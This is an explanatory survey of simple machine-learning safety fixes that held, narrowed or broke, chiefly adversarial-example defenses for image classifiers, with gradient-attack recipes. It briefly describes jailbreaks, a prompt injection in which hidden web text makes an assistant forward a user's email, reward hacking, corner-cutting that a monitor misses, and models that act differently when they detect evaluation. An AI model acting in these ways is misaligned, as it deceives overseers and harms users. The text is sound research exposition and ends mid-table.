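# Simple fixes in machine learning safety: which ones failed, which held, and why

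## What is a simple fix, and when has one failed?

Machine learning safety studies how to prevent harm from systems that learn from data, whether the harm comes from accidents, misuse or attacks. Many of the remedies people have proposed are *simple fixes*, meaning that they take a sentence or two to state and many people would think of them early. Examples include adding random noise to an image before it reaches the model, blocking any chatbot answer that contains dangerous instructions, and building an off switch.

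Defensive distillation is a training procedure meant to protect image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, from attack. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. Eight months later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, changed the attack slightly and made a protected network misread 96.4% of handwritten digits as a digit they chose. They concluded that protected networks were no more secure than ordinary ones. Judging whether this counts against the idea, the test or the original claim requires some terms that need background first.

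### How training works

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*. Developers train the network on labeled examples instead of writing rules for recognizing, say, a cat. They compute a *loss*, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong and small when it is right, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early layers in image models tend to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

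The algorithm computes each adjustment from the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change most increases a chosen score. Here the score is the loss, so moving the weights a small step against the gradient slightly reduces the error. Training repeats this step many times.

The same calculation works on the input, and this is what makes networks so easy to attack. An attacker who holds the weights still and treats the pixels as the adjustable numbers can step *along* the gradient and make the loss grow. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the usual recipe:

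x<sub>i+1</sub> = Proj( x<sub>i</sub> + α · normalize(∇L(x<sub>i</sub>, y)) )

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the image after i steps, y is its correct label, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and α sets the step size. Proj pulls the result back if it is too far from the original image. After perhaps a thousand steps, the image looks much the same, but the network often misclassifies it.

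Language models are neural networks that work on text, and developers build them in stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict what comes next in a text by processing billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful. *Fine-tuning* then trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with good answers.

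In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own outputs, and each is rewarded or penalized according to a score. The score may reflect which answers people prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Developers no longer have to write out the right answer to every question, but training now strengthens whatever earns the score, including ways of earning it without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Developers usually put more software around the finished model, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. A simple fix can be applied at any of these points, from the training data to the outer filter.

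### Attacks, and how researchers count them

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Formally, x′ is an adversarial example for an image x with true label y if the distance between x and x′ is below some small limit ε and the classifier gives x′ a label other than y. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US standards agency NIST, mentions stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs.

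A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and is trying to achieve. In a typical one for images, the attacker knows every weight in the model, can change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, and wants the model to give a wrong label, no matter which one. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker also knows how the defense works, because designs leak and attackers can often work them out by probing.

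Language models have brought two further kinds of attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intentions the attacker overrides. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets the model to produce what its developer forbids, for example by presenting a request for weapon instructions as research for a spy novel. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker gets the model to act against its user, for example by hiding text in a web page that tells an AI assistant to forward the user's private email. The NIST glossary also counts some attacks by the user as prompt injection.

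A *static test* runs a fixed set of attacks that existed before the defense did, such as last year's collection of jailbreak prompts against this year's filter. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker studies how the defense works and rewrites the request until it gets through. The two can produce very different results for the same defense. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 recent defenses for language models. Earlier evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

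The figure in that comparison is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of target cases, in which an attack achieves its aim. If a tester picks 100 forbidden requests and gets a usable answer to 40, the rate is 40%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies generally count cases, so a tester can raise the rate by trying each request more often. A request that works on 1% of tries has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>) of working at least once in 392 independent tries. They took the number 392 from a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% with that many sampled answers per request, and a rival scored 31% with one.

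A judge, often another language model, also has to decide whether each answer was harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge overcounts harmful answers from one system and undercounts them from the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%, and the second system wrongly appears safer.

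### Four fates

A fix is *broken* when someone has shown that it fails by the standard its proposers set. It is *abandoned* when people stop using it without refuting it, perhaps because it cost too much or they became interested in something else. An abandoned fix may have been a good one. A fix is *narrowed* when it works, but for less than its proposers claimed. It is *vindicated* when it has passed tests designed to make it fail.

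Defensive distillation was broken. Adding noise to images, or filtering them, looks more like a narrowed fix, because *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters Achieve Supralinear and Scalable Adversarial Robustness in CNNs* reports that each gives a real but modest gain against various attacks.

One successful attack within a defense's stated terms is enough to call it broken, but calling it vindicated would strictly require showing that no such attack exists, which testing alone cannot do. In practice, a fix counts as vindicated when capable people have tried hard to break it and had little success, so a later attack can still overturn that label.

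All of this assumes that the proposer made a definite claim. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a defense without a threat model is either impossible or trivial to refute. If the proposer says only that a classifier is "robust", a critic can refute the claim by painting over an entire stop sign, and the proposer can dismiss any subtler attack as not the kind they meant.

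Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense whose proposers promise safety against changes of size 1.5 or less in the L<sub>2</sub> norm (the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes). A critic then finds adversarial examples that are small by a different measure, the largest change to any single pixel. They call this useful research because it suggests that the defense may be of limited use in practice, but they do not count it as a break. Judging a defense only by what its proposers promised is fair to them, but it also gives them a reason to promise very little. Carlini and colleagues do set one limit, since they see no justification for a threat model in which the attacker is unaware of the defense.

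Even when a claim is clear, it may be unclear exactly what has failed. Sabre was a defense for image classifiers that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted for 2024. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces its apparent strength to a bug in the code that evaluated it. Correcting one line reduced its accuracy under attack to 0%. Sabre's authors responded with a modified version that included a component absent from the original paper and contained a second bug. The published claim failed, but whether a later version of Sabre might work and whether the idea behind it has merit are separate questions. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the defenses they examined, but left open whether the ideas behind them had merit.

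The claim is harder to define for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, note that an attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong label, while "harmful" text has no formal definition. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker may type. A user who pastes in a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output but learns nothing new. Two researchers can therefore read the same transcript and reasonably disagree about whether the defense failed.

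### Three sources of difficulty

How much a passed test is worth depends on what the fix is up against.

Sometimes a simple fix has to deal with *fixed data*, which does not change in response to the fix. For example, a classifier for cars may come to rely on the highway in the background, because cars and highways appear together in the training photographs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), explains that such a model can score well on similar photographs and then do arbitrarily badly on pictures from elsewhere. This problem is serious and can be hard to solve. But a fix that works on fresh data will keep working as long as conditions stay the same, so a static test is a reasonable way to check it.

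An outside attacker who adapts removes that assurance. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham describe security protocols of only two to five messages. Researchers kept finding bugs in them years after publication, because a hostile opponent could alter the messages at will. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", where the program has to cope only with random errors. The mathematician Norbert Wiener drew the same distinction in 1950, in a passage that appears in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, when he asked whether the scientist's enemy was a contrary force or merely the absence of order.

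Carlini and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with a calculation. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the flaw, so ordinary testing will almost certainly miss it. An attacker may instead find the bad input directly by following the gradient.

The remaining difficulty arises without an outsider, because the trained model's own behavior shifts in response to the fix. Suppose developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cutting corners. Training can push the model towards honest work or towards corner-cutting that the monitor misses, since both escape the penalty. This can happen even if the model has no plan or intention to do either. Testing has a related problem. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release carried by the Australian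 news agency AAP, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behavior accordingly, so a good score may hold only for the test. To judge such a fix, researchers have to train a model with it and then evaluate the model using a measure that played no part in the training.

A fix can face more than one of these at once. For example, a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests has to deal with users who rephrase them, and its training may have taught it to refuse only the phrasings its trainers thought to include.

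### Simple, easy and obvious

A fix is *simple* if it is short to state, *easy* if it takes little work to find and get right, and *obvious* if many people would come up with it unprompted. Simple fixes in the sense defined above are both short and obvious, but not necessarily easy. Anderson and Needham's protocols, for example, are only five messages long but hard to get right.

Simple attacks can also be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues found that their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried, and often close to plain gradient-following with a well-chosen loss. But no single strategy worked on all thirteen defenses, and finding the right one meant reading each paper and its source code for a weak point.

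A fix can also be short without being obvious. In *inoculation prompting*, developers ask for an unwanted behavior in the training prompts so that the model shows less of it when the request is absent. The idea fits in one sentence, but most people wouldn't suggest it first. Hindsight makes it hard to judge which ideas were obvious, because a short idea looks obvious once it has worked and naive once it has failed. Researchers studying how obvious ideas fare therefore have to identify them from what people were proposing before the results came in.

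## Does adding random noise protect an image classifier?

If small changes to a picture can fool a classifier, an obvious remedy is to train it on slightly altered pictures. The developer copies each training image several times, adds a little random noise to every pixel of each copy and keeps the original label, so the network learns to give the same answer for all the copies. The noise is usually *Gaussian*, meaning it follows the bell curve. Its strength is σ, the standard deviation of the change to each pixel value, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

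Adding noise only during training failed to protect classifiers from attackers. A later method, which also adds noise when the classifier is in use, has a mathematical proof and has held up, though it guarantees fairly little.

### Random changes and chosen changes

A linear classifier is the easiest case to analyze. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and picks one label if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Let w be the list of weights, ‖w‖ its length (the L<sub>2</sub> norm) and d the number of pixel values.

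Suppose an attacker may make a change of total length e. The best choice is to push each pixel in proportion to its weight, so that every pixel moves the score the same way. The score then shifts by

e‖w‖

Random noise of the same length raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, and most of these effects cancel. The typical shift is only about

e‖w‖ / √d

A color image of 32×32 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. The attacker's change therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise of the same size. A classifier can label nearly every noisy copy of a picture correctly and still fail on an attacker's change that is much smaller than the noise.

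*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) relates a classifier's error rate on noisy images to the distance of its nearest error. If a linear classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, its nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ) away from the clean image, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a 32×32 color image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. For the nearest error to be even 0.5 away, the classifier would have to misclassify no more than about one noisy copy in 3.5 million.

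Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the rule still holds for them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of its noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 (32×32 photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories). Most pictures were close to the linear prediction, though the match was rough for individual pictures. In one case, a network labeled 0.21% of the noisy copies "frog", the rule predicted an adversarial example at distance 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159.

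Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because they are about as close to the original images as the error rate in noise would predict. This is a reason to train on noisy images, since fewer errors in noise should mean that the nearest error is farther away. But errors have to become extremely rare before the distance grows much, and training does not get near that. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15 until it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly. It classified only 77.5% of new images with the same noise correctly, while an ordinary network gets 95% on clean ones.

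### The defense that failed

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) proposed combining noise training with a cap on the output of each unit in the network. They added ten noisy copies of each training picture, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and σ = 0.05 for CIFAR-10. The cap was meant to stop small disturbances from growing as they passed through the layers. They argued that training on attacks strengthens a network in only a few directions, while noise covers many, and that noise comes at "practically no cost".

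The main claim was that noise training would force an attacker to change a picture so much that a person would notice. In one test, a simple attack took small gradient steps until the label changed. Noise training more than doubled the change this attack needed, from 0.202 to 0.440 relative to the size of the picture.

Zantedeschi and colleagues also tested a much stronger attack, by Carlini and Wagner, but only in *transferred* form. They built the adversarial images against a different, unprotected network and then showed them to the protected one. The noise-trained network classified 97.9% of these digits correctly, compared with 93.1% for the same network without protection. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than the unprotected network, at 76.6% compared with 77.8%. Transferred attacks are a reasonable test of what an outsider could do, but they provide little evidence about an attacker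 who has the protected network. Yet the researchers had said that a good defense should withstand the strongest attack achievable in practice.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran that test in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defense from its description and applied their existing attack without modification. They picked a wrong label at random for each of 1,000 test pictures, and the attack made the network give that label every time, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The defense increased the average change needed to fool the network by about 30% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10, and noise alone accounted for essentially all of the increase. The altered pictures were no easier to spot than those that fool an unprotected network.

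The defense failed by the standard its proposers set. Training with noise does make the classifier slightly harder to fool, but requiring 20 or 30% more distortion from an attacker offers little protection when the original distortion was nearly invisible.

### Taking a vote

*Randomized smoothing* keeps the noise training and adds a second use of noise. Other researchers had proposed versions of it, some with no guarantee and some with a looser one, before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee. It works as follows:

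1. Train a network, the *base classifier*, on pictures with Gaussian noise of strength σ.
2. When a new picture arrives, make many copies of it and add fresh noise of the same strength to each.
3. Run the base classifier on every copy and count its answers as votes.
4. Return the label with the most votes, or abstain if the lead is too small to be reliable.

The whole procedure counts as a new classifier, the *smoothed classifier*. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the picture shorter than

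R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(p<sub>B</sub>))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Length here is again the L<sub>2</sub> norm.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Any attack that changes the picture by less than 0.64 leaves the answer at "cat", including attacks not yet invented. The radius would be about 1.16 if "cat" got 99% of the votes, and zero if the votes were evenly split.

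The proof rests on the fact that moving a picture moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. After a small move, the old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. Among all base classifiers that give "cat" 90% of the votes at the original picture, the one that loses the most votes is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the move. After a move of length m, the share of "cat" votes in this worst case is

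Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.9) − m/σ )

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. After a move of 0.3, "cat" still has about 75% of the votes, and it falls to 50% only at 0.64. Every other base classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for any network, whatever its design.

This is the same bell-curve rule that Ford and colleagues used to locate the nearest error of a linear classifier. Cohen and colleagues show that the smoothed version of a linear classifier is identical to the original. Smoothing helps with neural networks because they can have small pockets of error close to a picture. The base network mislabels an adversarial example in such a pocket, but the smoothed classifier labels it correctly if most noisy copies of it still get the right label.

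Smoothing compensates for the remaining gap between random and chosen changes by using noise far larger than the attack. On a 224×224 color image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a total length of about 97, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5 at which researchers often compare these methods. The base classifier therefore has to recognize objects in very noisy pictures, which is now the main difficulty.

### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

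Cohen and colleagues estimated p<sub>A</sub> because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. They used 100 noisy copies of each picture to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a value that p<sub>A</sub> almost certainly exceeds. For each picture, they allowed at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large.

The usual score is *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. No other certified defense had worked on ImageNet by then. The noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, to 67% for the classifier that scored 49% and to 44% for the one that scored 12%.

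These radii are small. A change of length 1.0 can turn one pixel value from black to full brightness, or shift 1,000 values by 8 steps on a 255-step scale. In the typical threat model, an attacker may shift every value by 8 steps, which on a 224×224 color image adds up to a length of about 12. A guarantee at radius 0.5 or even 3.0 therefore does not protect against such an attacker.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Using fewer copies reduces the radius, because a small sample cannot establish that p<sub>A</sub> is very close to 1. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius cannot go much beyond 4σ. Classifying a picture without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions by altering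 a picture so that the vote is nearly tied. The guarantee does not prevent this, because within the radius it rules out only wrong answers.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius is the largest anyone can guarantee from the vote shares alone. Later researchers have therefore mostly raised the scores by making the base classifier better at classifying noisy pictures. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) put a ready-made diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model cleans up each noisy copy and the classifier labels the result. The proof still applies because it makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so the two models together can count as one.

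In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report what appear to be the highest ImageNet scores so far, with certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0. They noticed that the diffusion model sometimes misestimates the noise and produces a picture unlike the original, so they trained the classifier on the worst of these mistakes. However, they tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so each score is uncertain by roughly nine percentage points either way.

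*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.0% and 51.2% on 500 pictures, using a single network that handles noise and classification in one step. Certifying a picture took 1 minute 41 seconds. A smaller version, using a tenth as many noisy copies, took 6 seconds and still reached 62.6% at radius 0.5. The slowest other method in the comparison took more than 52 minutes per picture and reached 64.6%.

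Much of the 2026 work aims to reduce this computing time. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based ones on ImageNet but certifies fewer pictures. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) cut the time per ImageNet picture from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 by replacing the noisy runs with a formula that approximates their outcome. The radius they report doesn't account for the error in that approximation, so it is not a guarantee in the same sense.

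A rival approach uses no noise. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. A single run then gives a radius that is certain, without sampling or a 0.1% chance of error. Their best network, with two billion weights, reached 22.4% at radius 1.0, still well below what smoothing achieved in 2019.

| Source | Method | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
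|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Smoothing with noise training | 49% | 37% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | Smoothing, one-step network | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Smoothing with a diffusion model | 74% | 64% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | No noise, limited rate of change | – | 22.4% |

*Certified accuracy on ImageNet. The 74% and 64% come from 100 test pictures.*

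### Noise against ordinary damage

Image damage from cameras and weather does not adapt to a defense, so a static test of it is reasonable. Ford and colleagues tested noise training on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. Average accuracy on the kinds of damage they could test, excluding Gaussian noise, rose from 45.0% to 52.6%.

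Much of that gain came from images with two other kinds of noise that resemble the training noise. Without those images, average accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 49.4%. Accuracy rose from 26.4% to 39.4% under one type of blur, but it fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% when the contrast changed.

The improvement was also fragile. The noise-trained network classified 57% of pictures correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% when Ford and colleagues used the benchmark's published files, which contain the same kind of pictures saved as compressed JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Noise training helps a good deal with noise and somewhat with blur, but it makes the network worse at handling a few other kinds of ordinary damage.

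Ford and colleagues suggest another use for noise, as a quick check on other defenses. They tested several published defenses, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had only appeared to work because of gradient masking. None improved accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise. The check can mislead, though. One MNIST network trained on attacks became more robust to small changes without getting better at classifying noisy digits.

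### From the broken version to the vindicated one

The defense that failed and the one that held up both train a network on images with added Gaussian noise, and the amount of noise does not explain why only one worked. Zantedeschi and colleagues used σ = 0.3 on handwritten digits, slightly more than the σ = 0.25 used for the 49% result on ImageNet, and the attack still succeeded every time.

The vote over noisy copies at prediction time changed the outcome, but it does not work without noise training. When Lin and colleagues applied standard smoothing to an ImageNet network trained only on clean pictures, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 0.2%, compared with 45.4% for a network trained on noise. Noise training makes the base classifier's votes agree, and the proof turns that agreement into a guaranteed radius.

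Cohen and colleagues also made a narrower claim. Zantedeschi and colleagues had claimed protection against a wide range of attacks and supported it with a list of attacks they had tried, so one attack they had not run directly against the protected network was enough to refute them. Cohen and colleagues claimed only that changes below a stated length would not alter the answer for a particular picture, and they proved it. An attacker can still make a larger change or exploit a bug in the code, but a better search for small changes will not help. The earlier defense added almost no computation, whereas this guarantee takes tens of thousands of runs of the network for each picture.

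## Why did many defenses for image classifiers look strong and then break?

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so they fail if the gradient is zero or points the wrong way. Many defenses from 2015 to 2020 disrupted the gradient in one of these ways but did not remove the adversarial examples, and their designers often didn't notice. The defenses looked secure because standard attacks failed, but they broke when someone adapted the attack.

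### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink neural networks. A developer trains a large network, the *teacher*, and then trains a smaller one to reproduce the teacher's probabilities instead of the plain labels. If a handwritten 7 looks somewhat like a 1, the teacher might give "7" a probability of 60% and "1" 40%. These *soft labels* show which digits resemble each other. For the defensive version, Papernot and colleagues made both networks the same size because their goal was robustness. They argued that training on plain labels makes a network overconfident, and that soft labels would make it react less sharply to small changes in a picture.

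The method relies on the last step of the classifier, the *softmax*. The network computes a score for each class, known as a *logit*, and the softmax converts these scores into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T)

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the logit for class i, and T is the *temperature*. Ordinary classifiers use T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Defensive distillation has four steps:

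1. Train the first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training pictures at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Set the temperature to 1 when the second network classifies new pictures.

The change of temperature in step 4 stopped the attacks. Suppose an ordinary network with only two classes gives a picture a logit of 3 for "7" and 0 for "1". At T = 1, the probabilities are 95.3% and 4.7%. During training at T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network has to learn logits of 300 and 0 to produce the same probabilities. When the temperature drops to 1, the softmax no longer shrinks the logits, and the probability of "1" becomes about 10<sup>−130</sup>.

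With two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the gap between the logits. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.045 for the ordinary network and about 10<sup>−130</sup> for the distilled one. These networks use 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent positive values smaller than about 10<sup>−45</sup>, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in.

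The scaled-up network has the same adversarial examples as the ordinary one, because the label depends only on which logit is largest. If a small change to the picture moves the ordinary network's logits from 3 and 0 to 1 and 2, it moves the scaled-up network's logits from 300 and 0 to 100 and 200, and both networks now label the picture "1".

Papernot and colleagues measured tiny gradients in distilled networks and took them as a sign of robustness. The average gradient was below 10<sup>−40</sup> for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures with distillation at a temperature of 100, compared with 8 without distillation. They showed mathematically that a higher temperature shrinks the gradient if the logits stay the same, but training makes the logits larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner found that the total size of a picture's logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a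 distilled one. Papernot and colleagues had assumed that the network would stay less sensitive after the temperature returned to 1, though they noted this needed further analysis.

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" tested defensive distillation on 100 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack could change up to 112 pixel values and tried to turn each picture into all nine wrong classes. On MNIST, the defense cut the attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. Raising the distillation temperature seemed to strengthen the defense: the attack still succeeded 24.67% of the time at T = 5, but 1.34% at T = 20. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

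Carlini and Wagner's main change was to divide the logits by T before the softmax, which restores the gradient without changing any label. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The revised attack fooled the distilled network on 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, but the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

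*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a stronger attack that works on the logits directly. It succeeded every time against distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation raised the average L<sub>2</sub> change the attack needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but not by enough to protect the networks.

Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment. The old attack's success rate dropped quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. With the new attack, temperature had no effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example (correlation −0.05), so a higher temperature had only made the old attack fail more often.

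A second attack broke the defense without using the distilled network's gradient, so hiding that gradient cannot stop this kind of attack. The attack used adversarial examples built to make an ordinary network misclassify them with high confidence. When that confidence was high enough, the distilled network misclassified all of them too.

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stops the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in a single step. Dividing the logits by T does not make that attack work again, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The defense still fails because the stronger attacks work against it. A follow-up, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a revised version.

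### Three ways to spoil a gradient

*Gradient masking* makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term *obfuscated gradients* for cases where the design of a defense makes gradient masking unavoidable. It examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand attackers who know the network completely, and none offered a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these fully and one partly, under each paper's own threat model.

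*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three types of obfuscated gradients. *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because some step in the defense has no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of on/off values. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, and raising it past 0.7 switches on a seventh value, so there is no slope to follow. But small changes to a picture can still flip some of these values, and the network behind the encoding is no harder to fool.

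Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense by running each picture through the real encoding but treating the encoding's steps as smooth ramps when they calculated the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many iterations still leads to an adversarial example. The designers had reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and the new attack reduced it to 0%.

The designers had also combined the encoding with training on attacks and reported 80% accuracy under direct attack. Adversarial examples copied from a different network reduced that to 67%. This should have been a warning that their direct attack was too weak, because an attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%. Training on attacks without the encoding gives roughly 50%, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack. Training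 against a weak attack had not taught the network to resist a strong one.

The same approach defeats two of the simplest proposed defenses, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels. A compressed picture looks almost the same as the original, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the compression did nothing. An ICLR paper tested these defenses along with cropping and two more elaborate ways of rebuilding the picture. It reported over 60% accuracy for its strongest versions, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0%.

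*Stochastic gradients* differ from one run to the next because the defense uses randomness. One of the ICLR defenses enlarged each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position inside a slightly larger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. An attack tuned to one combination may fail on the next. The designers tested attacks on a small set of combinations and said covering many more would be computationally impossible.

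Athalye and colleagues attacked one randomized defense by averaging the gradient over many random draws at each step, which steers the attack toward changes that work for nearly all draws. The defense's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten. Another defense randomly switched off units inside the network, and averaging the gradient over ten draws per step was enough to defeat it. Randomized smoothing also uses randomness, but it comes with a proof of robustness, whereas these defenses only made the gradient harder to estimate.

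*Exploding or vanishing gradients* occur when a defense passes the picture through a very long series of calculations. The gradient of the whole series is the product of one factor per step. A thousand factors of 0.9 multiply to about 10<sup>−46</sup>, and a thousand factors of 1.1 multiply to more than 10<sup>41</sup>, so the result is useless either way. PixelDefend, for example, used a model of natural pictures to adjust each image, one pixel at a time, toward a more likely one before classifying it. Its designers dismissed the possibility of attacking the whole system because the gradient vanished and the calculation took too much computing power.

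The cleaning step could change a picture only slightly, so Athalye and colleagues again calculated the gradient as if the step did nothing. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9%, from the 46% the designers had reported. The cleaning removed typical adversarial examples, but the attack found others that survived it.

| Defense | Test pictures | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
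|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
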